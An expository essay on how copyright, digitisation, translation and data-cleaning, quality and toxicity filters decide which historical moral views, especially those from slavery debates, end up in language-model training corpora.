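American copyright in older published works generally lasts 95 years from publication, so the cutoff for free use moves forward a year each January. Works from 1930 became free on 1 January 2026, which is why the makers of the period-only model talkie stopped at the end of 1930, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes an open English corpus, used the 2024 cutoff of 1929.

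Many later works are also out of copyright. For much of the twentieth century, American publishers had to print a copyright notice and later renew the copyright to keep a work protected, and Dell and colleagues note that local newspapers rarely did either. But someone has to check each work, and Langlais and colleagues did not try to include unrenewed works because they lacked the legal expertise.

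European law usually protects a work for 70 years after its author's death. When Langlais and colleagues couldn't find out when an author died, they allowed for the author living another 70 years after publication, which set the cutoff at 1884. Their Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Danish collections, among others, contain only titles from before that year. The Dutch collection therefore predates almost all of the country's campaign for women's suffrage, which succeeded in 1919. The corpus's American newspapers, by contrast, run to 1963.

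The shortage of twentieth-century books predates AI. For *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared* (2014), the legal scholar Paul Heald randomly sampled more than 2,000 new books on sale at Amazon and found more titles from the 1880s than from the 1980s. Anyone could reprint the older books because they were out of copyright, but books from the 1980s had often gone out of print and only the rights holder could bring them back. Heald's figures describe bookselling in the early 2010s, but the same copyright rules now determine which books an open corpus can include.

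The gap covers most of the period between 1931 and the arrival of the web in the 1990s. In those decades people argued about racial segregation, colonial rule, contraception and the criminal punishment of homosexuality. An open corpus has few of the books they wrote, but it does have American court judgments, because judges' opinions are in the public domain. The judgments in Common Corpus run from 1658 to 2020. Judges' opinions on segregated schools may therefore be easier to find than books on the subject by campaigners and segregationists.

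Closed laboratories have obtained such books in other ways. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that authors brought against the developer of the Claude models, Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from online collections, including Books3. Langlais and colleagues say that numerous models were trained on Books3 before it was removed after a takedown notice. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper.

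Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the claims over those copies for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million works. The twentieth-century gap may therefore be much smaller in the training text of commercial models than in that of open ones. Nobody outside the companies can say how much smaller, because neither the order nor the settlement shows how much text from each decade the models trained on.

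### How old is the text on the web?

Even a million library books are a small part of a modern training corpus. Langlais and colleagues report that recent models whose training size is public were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. The Harvard release would make up 0.7% to 1.7% of such a corpus. Much of the rest comes from web crawls, bulk copies of web pages that a program collects by following links. The best-known public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit that has released these copies since 2008.

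Most web text was posted recently. The best available measurement comes from Jesse Dodge and colleagues' *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, an English corpus made from an April 2019 web crawl. They sampled web addresses and looked up when the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, first saved each one. About 92% of the dates fell within roughly the decade before the crawl. These dates approximate when a page was posted, but its text may be much older. A page first saved in 2012 might contain a speech that Frederick Douglass gave in 1852.

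No one seems to have published a breakdown of a web crawl by when its text was written. Producing one would be hard because a single page can contain material from several dates. An essay from 2015 might quote three sentences by Frederick Douglass, and a historian's article might paraphrase a planter without quoting him. Anyone compiling the breakdown would have to decide whether to date the page, each quotation or each idea.

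Crawls also miss many of the places where old text is kept. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the thousand largest websites in FineWeb, a widely used filtered crawl, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. One reason is that they collected large PDF files, while ordinary crawlers mostly retrieve web pages.

Texts in old collections are hard to date too. *Wieszcz-XIX* and the Harvard release mostly rely on dates from library catalogues, but open collections of classical Chinese often have none. *Lüshi-1840* was meant to include only works composed before 1840. Each book was first assigned to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, into the Liang dynasty of 502–557, because his surname is also the dynasty's name. The resulting corpus contained twentieth-century writing and hardly any text from the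 Qing dynasty, which began in 1644.

In their second attempt, they had a language model classify the books using their titles, catalogue entries and the first characters of their text, then deleted paragraphs that showed signs of later editing. An audit still found at least four books that appeared to be too recent, as well as 2,741 notes by a modern editor in one medical classic. In such an edition, a moral argument may be ancient and its commentary modern, but a model trained on it learns both as one text.

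### The languages of the record

Most of the text in the large open collections is in western European languages. In the table below, the Common Corpus figures are shares of all its text, including the 14% that is computer code.

| Language | Harvard release | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| French | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| German | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| Latin | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Spanish | 2.2% | 2.3% |
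| Russian | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Polish | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Chinese | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Arabic | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Common Corpus has more than four times as much Latin as Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi combined. Langlais and colleagues took its historical works only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, partly so that they could apply familiar copyright rules. Old writing in those four languages does survive. *Lüshi-1840* alone trained on 1.28 billion characters of classical Chinese that other people had already transcribed. Web crawls have a different mix. According to Common Crawl's statistics, English accounts for a little over 40% of pages, while Russian, German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and French have roughly 4–6% each. A model that gets its Chinese from the web and its old books from Western libraries may learn modern Chinese opinions from Chinese text, but far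 older opinions mainly from text in English, French and German.

Figures for small languages are less reliable. Cargnelutti and colleagues used software to detect the language of each passage and counted 379 languages. Their count includes 652 million tokens of Interlingua, slightly more than for Welsh. Interlingua is an invented language published in 1951, and only about 2% of the dated volumes are from the 1950s or later, so most of those tokens are probably misidentified Latin, Italian or badly scanned text. A long list of detected languages is therefore weak evidence that a corpus contains what speakers of those languages thought.

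The supply of old text is even more uneven. Luo and colleagues report that talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens of English. Kocur's Polish corpus has 3.1 billion words, or about 6.75 billion tokens, so talkie had nearly forty times as much. The comparison is rough because the two projects covered different periods and the number of tokens per word varies by language. But Kocur could not have collected much more from the Internet Archive, because the corpus already includes most of the roughly 358,000 items that the search there returned.

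Some of the shortage came from access rules. According to Kocur, Poland's national library holds the best newspapers and magazines of the period in its digital collection, Polona. When Kocur collected the corpus in the summer of 2026, Polona required a login to download text, so the corpus included none of its holdings. By November the same text was free to download. Kocur also left out HathiTrust, which allows bulk downloads only under a formal agreement. French is plentiful in Common Corpus partly because France's national library has an open-data programme. A language's share of a corpus can depend on libraries' download policies as well as on how much its speakers wrote.

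### What translation adds and selects

Translations bring moral views into a corpus from languages it otherwise barely includes. An English reader in 1910 could find the *Laws of Manu*, the Qur'an and the Confucian classics in *The Sacred Books of the East*, a fifty-volume series edited by the Oxford scholar Max Müller. A corpus of old English books may contain the same translations. Without them, a model trained only on such books would learn about these traditions mainly from the accounts of travellers, missionaries and administrators.

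But a book gets translated only if a translator chooses it and a publisher expects it to sell. Müller's series favoured scriptures and ancient law codes, which record what priests and scholars taught. They are a poor guide to what a farmer in Bengal thought a son owed his father. James Legge, who had gone to China as a missionary, translated the Confucian volumes and had to decide which English moral words matched the Chinese ones. Some translators left passages out of the new language. The Loeb Classical Library's 1919 edition of the Roman poet Martial gave the most obscene epigrams in Italian instead of English, so an English corpus that includes the book lacks some of the frankest Roman writing about sex.

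Copyright also affects which translations enter a corpus. New English translations of Plato are protected, but the one by Benjamin Jowett, a nineteenth-century Oxford clergyman, is out of copyright, so an open corpus is more likely to present Greek ethics in his wording. Translations can also be misdated. Wolne Lektury, a Polish digital library that Kocur used, files each book by the literary period of the original work, so eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s got into a corpus that was meant to end in 1918.

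Translations were about a quarter of the documents Kocur took from that library but only 0.3% of the whole corpus, because scanned periodicals make up the vast majority of it. Nobody counted the translations among the scans. The contrast suggests that a curated collection of literature contains far more foreign thought than a newspaper archive, so a developer who changes the mix of sources also changes how many cultures the corpus includes.

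Brian Thompson and colleagues found in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in less common languages. The kind of content translated suggested that site owners were converting low-quality English pages in bulk. Millions of words in a language can therefore be added to a corpus without including any of its speakers' own views.

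Translation also makes some views appear much more often than others. Corpus builders usually remove duplicates by looking for shared wording. Kocur's program, for instance, compared runs of five words and could fail to match two editions of the same book if their spelling differed enough. Two translations of Plato share even less wording, so both stay in the corpus, along with the Greek original and versions in other languages. A Polish pamphlet from 1890 that nobody translated appears at most once.

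## How cleaning, quality and toxicity filters treat old moral text

Before a model trains on digitised text, corpus builders run programs that check each document's language and legibility, score it for quality and offensive content, and remove duplicates. The builders then decide how often to repeat what remains, and some have a language model rewrite part of it. These steps determine the filtering and repetition factors in the selection chain. Engineers designed most of them for web pages, and few researchers have tested them on old print.

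### Language and legibility checks

A language check rejects documents that do not look like the corpus's intended language. Kocur published the thresholds for the Polish corpus and the reasons for them. Scanned documents had to pass four checks.

| Gate | Rule | What it was meant to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | At least 60% | Tables, indexes and failed scans |
| Stopwords | At least 3% | Text in other languages |
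| Polish accented letters | At least 4% | Other languages in Latin script, such as Italian |
| Cyrillic letters | Under 0.5% | Bilingual gazettes from the period of Russian rule |

Raising the minimum share of stopwords (very common words such as "and" or "in") from 3% to 5% would have discarded 373 files, including Orgelbrand's encyclopedia, which Kocur calls "the densest available source of what a 19th-century Pole knew". Encyclopedia entries are full of names, dates and abbreviations, which probably explains its low share of stopwords. The discarded files would have been about 0.1% of the documents but 1.7% of the text, because they were about thirteen times as long as average. A handbook for confessors written in the same clipped style could be discarded for the same reason.

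Kocur also deleted individual lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. These lines made up 12% of the downloaded text and contained 52% of its digits. This rule would probably delete a reformer's table of child workers' wages but keep a mill owner's reply in prose.

Legibility checks are meant to catch bad scans. Langlais and colleagues used a program that guesses the language of a whole document and then of every run of seven words in it. In clean text the guesses match, but misread words produce runs in no recognisable language. A passage from the *Mercure Français* of 25 January 1793 scored 59%. It reports unrest in Sweden over the arrest of the writer Thomas Thorild and quotes an appeal to the regent, apparently to set reason free without making people buy that freedom with blood. The appeal is among the most garbled lines. A dataset builder who required a score of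 at least 60% would discard the whole passage.

Strict limits can also remove a lot of text. Discarding every scanned document in which more than 5% of the words looked corrupted would have removed 2% of Kocur's scanned text, and a 3% limit would have removed 13%. Kocur kept all of these documents. In the British newspapers discussed above, errors seemed to be most common in the cheapest titles, so a strict limit would probably remove more of the penny press than of the expensive papers.

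### Quality classifiers

Developers train a quality classifier on two sets of text, one they consider good and one taken at random from the web. The classifier learns which words and phrases distinguish the two sets, then scores each new document by how closely it resembles the good set. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the good set consisted of Wikipedia, books and web pages that were popular on Reddit.

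Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. A doubling of the local house price, for example, went with a score about one point higher on a 100-point scale. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

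Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidency scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, while using the first or second person lowered it by five. The scores did not reflect accuracy, since articles from unreliable news sites scored as high as those from reliable ones. Among works that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than prose.

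Gururangan and colleagues did not test historical text. If the same patterns hold there, a short first-person petition or a ballad against enclosure would score lower than a long treatise on property. The classifier would then add to the advantage treatise writers already had, since their work was more likely to be published and to survive.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested a quality classifier later than GPT-3's, which Google had used for its PaLM model. The researchers trained 28 models on collections that differed in their filtering, sources or date. Removing the lowest-scoring documents improved the models' answers to questions in almost every field, even though it left less training text. The exception was questions about books, where performance fell by 2–7%. Books scored high for quality but were also the most toxic of the sources,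 so a toxicity filter can remove the same books that a quality filter keeps.

Longpre and colleagues also compared models trained on web crawls that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The models did worse on test material from before or after their training data, and further training on material from the same years as the test material did not close the gap. The comparison covers only nine years, so it is weak evidence about how well a model trained on recent web pages would handle a sermon from 1790.

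Some newer pipelines set different rules for each source. *The Common Pile v0.1* applied language, quality and toxicity thresholds to its web pages and kept 6.9 million of the 51.1 million. It set none of these thresholds for the Public Domain Review, an online journal about out-of-copyright works, and kept 1,406 of its 1,412 documents. Kocur also exempted the hand-transcribed library from all four gates. Such exemptions can protect old writing from a standard based on web pages, but only if someone has already collected that writing as a separate source.

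### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The simplest toxicity filter is a list of banned words. The web corpus C4 excludes every page that contained a word from one such list. Dodge and colleagues audited C4 and found that the list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation and pages associated with Black and Hispanic authors. Many of the removed pages were inoffensive. Some were legislative discussions of same-sex marriage, so matching on words alone removed part of a moral debate.

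Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on samples of a 2024 web crawl. "Slave" and "blacks" were among the five most frequent matches for one list of hate terms. In American newspapers of the 1850s, that list would flag both abolitionists and slaveholders. Toxicity classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, often disagreed with each other. One flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged. A quality filter that used Wikipedia as its example of good text removed about 15% of all sentences but kept about nine in ten of the toxic ones.

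Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent ones described their filters only vaguely or not at all. Outsiders therefore can't tell which old texts the filters removed from the largest models' training data. Even open projects still use blocklists. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes a large web corpus, relies on them to remove offensive content and warns that some may still get through.

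Corpus builders sometimes exclude a whole source by hand. When Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) built *The Pile*, a widely used open corpus, they left out the record of debates in the US Congress from 1800 onward because it contained a lot of extremely racist material. This removed the speeches of segregationists and of the members who argued against them, although some may have entered the corpus through web pages. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) instead kept offensive language in *Pile of Law*, a collection of legal texts, partly because it often appears where a court is describing the facts of a case.

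### Celadon, a classifier for public-domain text

In *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), Arnett, Jones and colleagues describe a toxicity filter built for the old books and newspapers in Common Corpus. They first tried an existing classifier, trained on modern web text, which scores passages for toxicity from 0 to 1. It gave 0.99 to both a passage from Deuteronomy about forbidden foods and tithes and a newspaper report of a murder. An inscription on a French church bell, printed in capitals and damaged by OCR, scored 0.97. The researchers suspect that archaic wording, capital letters, scanning errors and words such as "army" raise scores. They chose these examples from the highest-scoring texts, so the examples don't show how often the classifier fails this way.

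Their own classifier, Celadon, gives each passage five separate scores:

- bias based on race or origin
- bias based on gender or sexuality
- religious bias
- bias based on ability or disability
- violence and abuse.

Each score runs from 0 to 3. A passage that mentions a stereotype or an act of violence objectively should get 0. Implied bias gets 1, and openly stated bias without aggression gets 2. Passages that promote hatred, claim one group's superiority or call for violence get 3, as do persuasive presentations of a stereotype.

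To train Celadon, Arnett and colleagues scored a small set of newspaper passages by hand and used the scores to refine their instructions for Meta's Llama 3.1, which then scored two million passages in nine European languages, including Latin. Celadon learned from about 640,000 of these, roughly half of which had at least one score above zero. It is much smaller than Llama and about 40 times as fast. On passages held back from training, its accuracy was 70–75%, depending on the category, after correcting for the large number of zeros. But this accuracy is measured against Llama's scores, so it doesn't show where Llama was wrong.

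The hand-scored passages show how difficult the task is. One newspaper article complained that idle white Southerners lived off the labour of Black workers. The annotators noted that the writer was criticising this system, but still gave the article 2 for racial bias. A column of exercises to help women stay slim got 3 for gender bias, the same level as open hatred. A report about "four drunken Indians" got 0 for bias, although the annotators described its wording as derogatory in their notes. These are only a few passages, but the researchers used the set they came from to tune Llama's instructions.

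### Advocates, victims and the case for filtering

A toxicity filter can remove writing both by people who defended a cruelty and by people who suffered it. Frederick Douglass's 1845 autobiography describes in detail how a slaveholder whipped his aunt, while many defenders of slavery wrote calm essays about scripture and political economy. A classifier that flags insults, threats and violence might therefore remove Douglass's account and keep the essays defending slavery.

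That is an inference, because no one seems to have counted how many advocates and victims a filter removes from a historical corpus. Kocur measured how much old text was lost to language and legibility checks. Arnett and colleagues measured toxicity scores on old text but did not sort the passages by what their writers were arguing. The findings about whose writing is favoured by quality classifiers, and most of those about word lists, come from modern text.

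The case for filtering is nevertheless strong. A raw web crawl is full of repeated boilerplate, stray code and pornography, and removing low-quality pages makes models more useful. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filtering also made models less likely to produce toxic text. Models can also learn to produce such text from old print. Kocur's models, which trained on Polish text without a toxicity filter, continued a period phrase about "the Jewish question" with antisemitic claims. Arnett and colleagues add that anyone who downloads an open model can undo safeguards added after pretraining, so developers have a good reason to filter the data first.

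Filtering out toxic text may make a model worse at recognising it. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on the most heavily filtered text were the worst at identifying toxic language. The best were those trained on text from which the researchers had removed the least toxic documents and kept the more toxic ones. The tests used modern examples, but a model that has seen few open defences of slavery may be similarly bad at recognising one. Kocur prefers not to filter the training text, because removing prejudice would spoil the models for historical research, and recommends filtering what the public sees instead. That makes sense for a research model, but a company training a general chatbot may reasonably choose to filter the training text.

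### Removing duplicates and repeating favourites

Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes training time and encourages a model to memorise. Kocur's program compared the five-word runs in two documents by their Jaccard similarity:

J = runs found in both documents / different runs found in either document

The program treated documents with a J of 0.8 or more as duplicates and kept the longest. Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so it first looked for matches between short numerical fingerprints. This search finds a pair with probability 1 − (1 − J⁸)⁸, which is 77% when J is 0.8 and 99% when it is 0.9. The program removed 418 documents, or 0.2% of the text.

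Scanning errors can hide duplicates. In the passages that Kocur could correct by hand, about 4.7% of words were wrong. Suppose two libraries scan the same book, each with that error rate and with errors scattered at random. A five-word run survives intact in both scans only if all ten words are right, which happens 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 62% of the time. J is then about 0.62 / (2 − 0.62) ≈ 0.45, far below the threshold. A corpus may therefore keep several copies of a badly scanned work but only one of a cleanly scanned work. Kocur found some books and newspaper issues that had escaped deduplication in this way.

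When deduplication works, it keeps only one copy of each text, so a catechism that a church reprinted for generations of schoolchildren counts no more per page than a pamphlet that hardly anyone bought.

Developers then add repetition back for text they favour. Langlais and colleagues trained one model on the whole of Common Corpus and then on three more passes through a filtered subset, which contained about half the tokens. The model trained on the favoured half four times and the other half once, so the favoured half's share of training tokens rose from 50% to 80%. The influence of old texts that fail a filter can therefore fall sharply even if they stay in the corpus.

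### Text rewritten by another model

Some dataset builders now use language models to change the documents. Langlais and colleagues repaired scanning errors with a program based on Llama 3. The program is generally faithful and rarely alters correct words, but it can rewrite the text on badly damaged pages. If half of an argument is illegible, it may fill the gap with words that are likely under a model trained mostly on modern text.

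Arnett and colleagues use rewriting for another purpose. They add up a passage's five Celadon scores and treat it according to the total.

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0–3, with no single score of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 3 from a single category, or a total of 4–6 | Keep and add a content warning |
| 7 or more | Rewrite |

Llama writes the warnings in the language of the passage and explains on cultural, ethical, legal or moral grounds why the passage may be harmful. The researchers do not give Llama the category that Celadon flagged, and it can classify the passage as harmless. The old argument stays in the corpus with a modern judgment attached.

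To get the highest scores, Llama has to remove all toxicity while staying close to the original style, tone and word choice. Arnett and colleagues report that when a passage contains only a toxic belief, Llama rewrites all of it "in an anti-toxic manner". In the selection chain, this moves text from one view to its opponents. A model trained on what looks like a Victorian newspaper could then learn that its writer held an opinion the writer actually attacked.

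Using total scores also favours some kinds of writing over others. A passage needs points in at least three categories to reach 7. An essay that argues only for racial inferiority can score no more than 3, so it stays in its original words with a warning. An enslaved woman's account of rape and whipping involves race, sex and violence. It should score 0 if Celadon classifies it as a description, but the hand-scored examples suggest that the subject alone can raise a score. Arnett and colleagues set lenient thresholds because they consider over-correction almost as harmful as under-correction. They also instruct Llama to return a passage unchanged if it finds nothing toxic, so the woman's account could still survive intact.

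## How the losing sides of moral debates appear in text

A pretraining corpus can contain a lot of text from the losing side of an old moral debate, meaning the position that law or majority opinion later rejected. Some losing sides left large bodies of writing, while others left only the passages that an opponent chose to quote.

### Four kinds of losing side

The American defenders of slavery lost completely in law and in public opinion, but they had published so many sermons, treatises and novels beforehand that their views still survive in their own words.

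In the late 170s the Greek philosopher Celsus wrote *The True Word*, an attack on Christianity. He complained that Christian teachers in cobblers' and wool-workers' shops encouraged children to disobey their fathers, and that barbarians would overrun the empire if everyone shirked public duties as Christians did. No copy survives, but about seventy years later the theologian Origen quoted the book passage by passage in his reply, *Against Celsus*, and scholars have reconstructed much of it from those quotations. A model trained on *Against Celsus* can learn Celsus's arguments in something close to his wording, but Origen's rebuttal follows nearly every one.

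Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, was respectable for decades. George Hunter recommended it to American teenagers in his 1914 school textbook, *A Civic Biology*. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's compulsory sterilisation law by eight votes to one, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. After the Second World War the word became pejorative. The *Annals of Eugenics* became the *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954, and *Eugenics Quarterly* became *Social Biology* in 1969. Many of the movement's best-known books appeared before 1931, so an open corpus can include them, but recent text about eugenics is mostly history and condemnation. A search for the word will miss later writers who made similar proposals under another name.

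The American campaign against alcohol won a constitutional amendment that banned the sale of drink from 1920, but another amendment repealed the ban in 1933. By then the campaigners had produced a huge literature of tracts, hymns, school lessons and newspapers. The Anti-Saloon League, which ran its own printing works in Ohio, published a six-volume *Standard Encyclopedia of the Alcohol Problem* between 1925 and 1930. These books were not destroyed, and most are now out of copyright. Whether the campaigners appear as the losing side depends on when a corpus ends. Prohibition is still the law in a corpus that stops at the end of 1930, like the one used to train the period-only model talkie.

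So the saying fits Celsus fairly well and the other three badly. In those three cases, defeat changed who wrote about the view afterwards more than it removed old text.

### Advocacy and mention

Advocacy text is text whose author argues for a position. Plenty of other text mentions a position without arguing for it, such as when a historian describes it, an opponent condemns it, or a reporter quotes someone who holds it. A keyword search doesn't distinguish advocacy from these other mentions.

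Suppose, for example, that researchers search a small corpus for every document that mentions a particular view, then sort those documents by how their authors treat it.

| Period | Advocate | Condemn | Describe or quote | All mentions | Advocacy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 60% |
| 1900s | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 20% |
| 2000s | 10 | 390 | 600 | 1,000 | 1% |

The advocacy share falls from 60% to 1% while mentions rise tenfold, an increase that could look like growing support on a chart of word frequency. Even if advocates had kept up their output of 60 documents, their share would have fallen below 6%. The three periods together contain 1,300 documents, of which 110 are advocacy, and more than half of those 110 come from the 1850s.

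Counting whole documents also misses quotations. *The Liberator*, the abolitionist weekly that William Lloyd Garrison founded in Boston, reprinted proslavery articles in a column called "Refuge of Oppression", so some of its text was written by defenders of slavery. In the last row of the table, suppose that 200 of the 600 describing documents each quote 50 words from an advocate, and that the ten advocacy documents are 2,000 words each. Quotations then supply 10,000 of the advocates' 30,000 words. Fiction is even harder to classify, because a novelist who hates slavery may write a persuasive speech for a slaveholding character.

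### Slavery's defenders and opponents in print

In 1831 Garrison launched *The Liberator* and Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia. Daly's *Proslavery Writing* describes the wave of Southern works defending slavery that followed. Religious works sold best. The most popular tract, by the Virginia Baptist minister Thornton Stringfellow, collected biblical passages in favour of slaveholding. Stringfellow argued that God had blessed Abraham while he owned slaves, that Leviticus permitted holding foreigners in bondage, and that Paul had sent the runaway Onesimus back to his master.

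Other defenders of slavery argued from economics or biology, and they contradicted each other. In 1832 Thomas Dew called slavery a natural product of market forces that governments should leave alone. In the 1850s George Fitzhugh argued that a slave society was better than a capitalist one. The biologist Josiah Nott claimed that Black people were a separate creation. This offended his allies because it contradicted Genesis, not because it was racist. Racist assumptions run through all of this literature, as Daly notes, but there was no single proslavery case, so anyone testing whether a model can state one should expect several versions.

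Ministers wrote a large share of the published defences of American slavery. *The Greatest Proslavery Army*, an essay on the conservative clergy, cites a review of 279 proslavery publications from before the Civil War, of which clergymen definitely wrote 130. The historian Larry Tise listed 275 clergymen who defended slavery between 1790 and 1865 and, Baptist Message reports, found that they wrote almost half of the defences published in America. Not all of them were Southerners, and Tise argued in *Proslavery* that their way of thinking began in conservative New England and reached the South late.

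The volume of this writing makes white Southerners seem more united than they were. According to Daly, after 1831 they drove opponents of slavery out of the region and violently punished public dissent, so a Southerner with doubts had good reason not to publish them. Some of this writing also found few readers, including the Southern novels written to answer Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852). Stowe's novel sold 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year, according to The Root's *How Many Slave Narratives Were There?*.

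Slavery's opponents relied heavily on newspapers. Garrison published *The Liberator* every week until the end of 1865, about 1,800 issues, for roughly 3,000 subscribers. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, founded *The North Star* in 1847. In 1837 a mob in Alton, Illinois, killed the abolitionist editor Elijah Lovejoy as he defended his press. Southern editors reprinted passages from *The Liberator* to alarm their readers, so some abolitionist sentences survive in proslavery papers too. A corpus made mainly from library books probably represents proslavery ministers' treatises better than the abolitionists' weeklies.

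### What formerly enslaved people published

Enslaved people were on the winning side of the argument about slavery, but they published far less about it than proslavery clergymen did. William Andrews and colleagues at the University of North Carolina have listed 204 book-length autobiographies by enslaved or formerly enslaved people, according to The Root. Half of them appeared by the end of the Civil War in 1865. The United States had nearly four million enslaved people in 1860 alone. Tise's list of proslavery clergymen has almost three times as many entries as the list of narratives published up to 1865.

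Writing by enslaved people is scarce because laws and owners kept most of them from learning to write. Digitisation is not the cause, since Documenting the American South's *North American Slave Narratives* makes every surviving autobiography by enslaved and formerly enslaved people published in English up to 1920 freely available online.

The enslaved people who published narratives were not typical. Women wrote only five of the 102 narratives up to 1865. Fewer than 5% of enslaved people escaped successfully, yet fugitives wrote about 35% of the narratives. The writers were also more likely to come from the Upper South, and most were unusually gifted and literate. A corpus therefore contains far more of the views on slavery of men who fled Maryland than of women who spent their lives in Mississippi cotton fields.

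White abolitionists helped produce many slave narratives, and wrote some of them down from dictation. According to Documenting the American South, antebellum narratives generally had a preface by a white author, and often letters at the end vouching for the narrator's character. Readers wanted accounts of cruelty and escape more than a narrator's inner life. After the Civil War, most authors presented slavery as a test that had proved their industry and their readiness for citizenship. White Southerners were much more receptive to the best-selling example, Booker T. Washington's *Up from Slavery* (1901), than to memoirs about continuing injustice.

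Although the opponents of slavery won, freed people lost the debate over whether they were owed pay for their years of enslaved labour. In August 1865 Jourdon Anderson, a freedman in Ohio, dictated a reply to his former owner, who had asked him to come back to work in Tennessee. Anderson first asked for $11,680 in back wages. Congress had compensated slaveholders in the District of Columbia in 1862, but it never paid freed people for their labour.

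Klein considers what such archives mean for language models in an essay responding to a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which criticised the race to build ever larger models. She asks whether these models are too big and too compromised for humanities scholars to use, but gives no definite answer. In discussing the archives of slavery, she borrows the historian Jessica Marie Johnson's phrase "null values" for spaces held open for people who certainly existed but whose stories are unknown. In a database, a null marks a missing value, which is different from zero. A token count cannot record that difference, because it is zero both for a view that nobody held and for one that a million people held but could not write down.

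Klein also argues that a single voice from the margins can teach a scholar as much as a large group at the centre, or even more. This is true for a historian reading Harriet Jacobs, who hid from her owner in an attic for seven years. Training includes no comparable judgment that a text is rare and valuable, so Jacobs's book gets extra weight only if developers decide to repeat it in the training data.

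### The interviews of the 1930s

The largest collection of testimony comes from the Federal Writers' Project, a Depression-era government programme that employed jobless writers. Between 1936 and 1938 its staff interviewed about 2,300 formerly enslaved people. This was less than 2% of those still alive, according to the Library of Congress's *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, and interviewers seem to have chosen mainly people who lived near their offices. Most interviewees had known slavery only as children or adolescents, and 16% had turned 21 by 1865, according to *Sambo and the Slave Narratives*. Many were very poor, and some hoped the interviewer could get them government help.

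Most of the interviewers were white, in a region where offending a white person could be dangerous. A few came from families that had owned slaves. Martin Jackson, who had been enslaved himself, said of other former slaves, "When the door is open, they tell how kind their masters was." The historian Paul Escott coded all the interviews by hand, along with similar ones from Fisk University. Of the people who spoke to white interviewers, 72% rated their food under slavery as good and 26% expressed unfavourable views of their former masters. Among those who spoke to Black interviewers, the figures were 46% and 39%.

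The two groups of interviewers worked in different places, so some of the gap might reflect regional differences. In the thesis *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin*, Kambhampati (2018) compared word frequencies and topics in 1,463 interviews for which the interviewer's race was known, then tried to allow for region by repeating the comparison on the 735 from Arkansas. People spoke much more about whipping and slave patrols to Black interviewers. An automated attempt to measure feelings towards masters failed because adding up the positive and negative words in a sentence was too crude for this testimony. The distortion also depended on the subject. The Library of Congress essay cites a study that found no sign that the interviewer's race affected what people reported about family relationships.

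Some interviewees spoke indirectly. James Bolton of Georgia told a white interviewer that his master never let an overseer whip anyone, then added that the master did it himself and "sho' could burn 'em up with that lash". The historian Catherine Stewart, whose research is the subject of Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016), interprets this as using humour and stereotype to tell the truth about violence. A classifier or a hurried reader could easily mistake the interview for praise of a kind master.

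Editors then changed some of the transcripts. In Texas, most of what they deleted offended white ideas of proper race relations. In Virginia, the state director, Eudora Ramsay Richardson, did not believe a Black interviewer's report that a slaveholder had crushed Henrietta King's jaw while whipping her as a girl. Richardson visited King, saw the injury and heard the same story almost word for word. She still had white staff check everything the Black interviewers produced.

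These interviews are unusually easy to add to a training corpus. Kambhampati used the copies on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, because volunteers had transcribed them by hand and they were much cleaner than the Library of Congress's scanned text. White interviewers conducted about 1,900 of the 2,358 interviews. If Black interviewers conducted the rest and Escott's percentages apply, the people interviewed expressed an unfavourable attitude towards a master in about 28% of the whole collection, compared with 39% of the interviews that Black interviewers conducted.

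### The Lost Cause and modern scholarship

For decades after the Civil War, Southern writers celebrated the Confederacy as righteous in the literature of the Lost Cause, which Daly considers nearly as varied and voluminous as the proslavery works had been. Few of these writers wanted slavery back, but they argued that it had been kindly and that the South had fought honourably. Some of the old arguments about race also reappeared in defences of segregation. A model could learn a favourable picture of slavery from this writing, even though a strict count of advocacy for slavery would leave much of it out.

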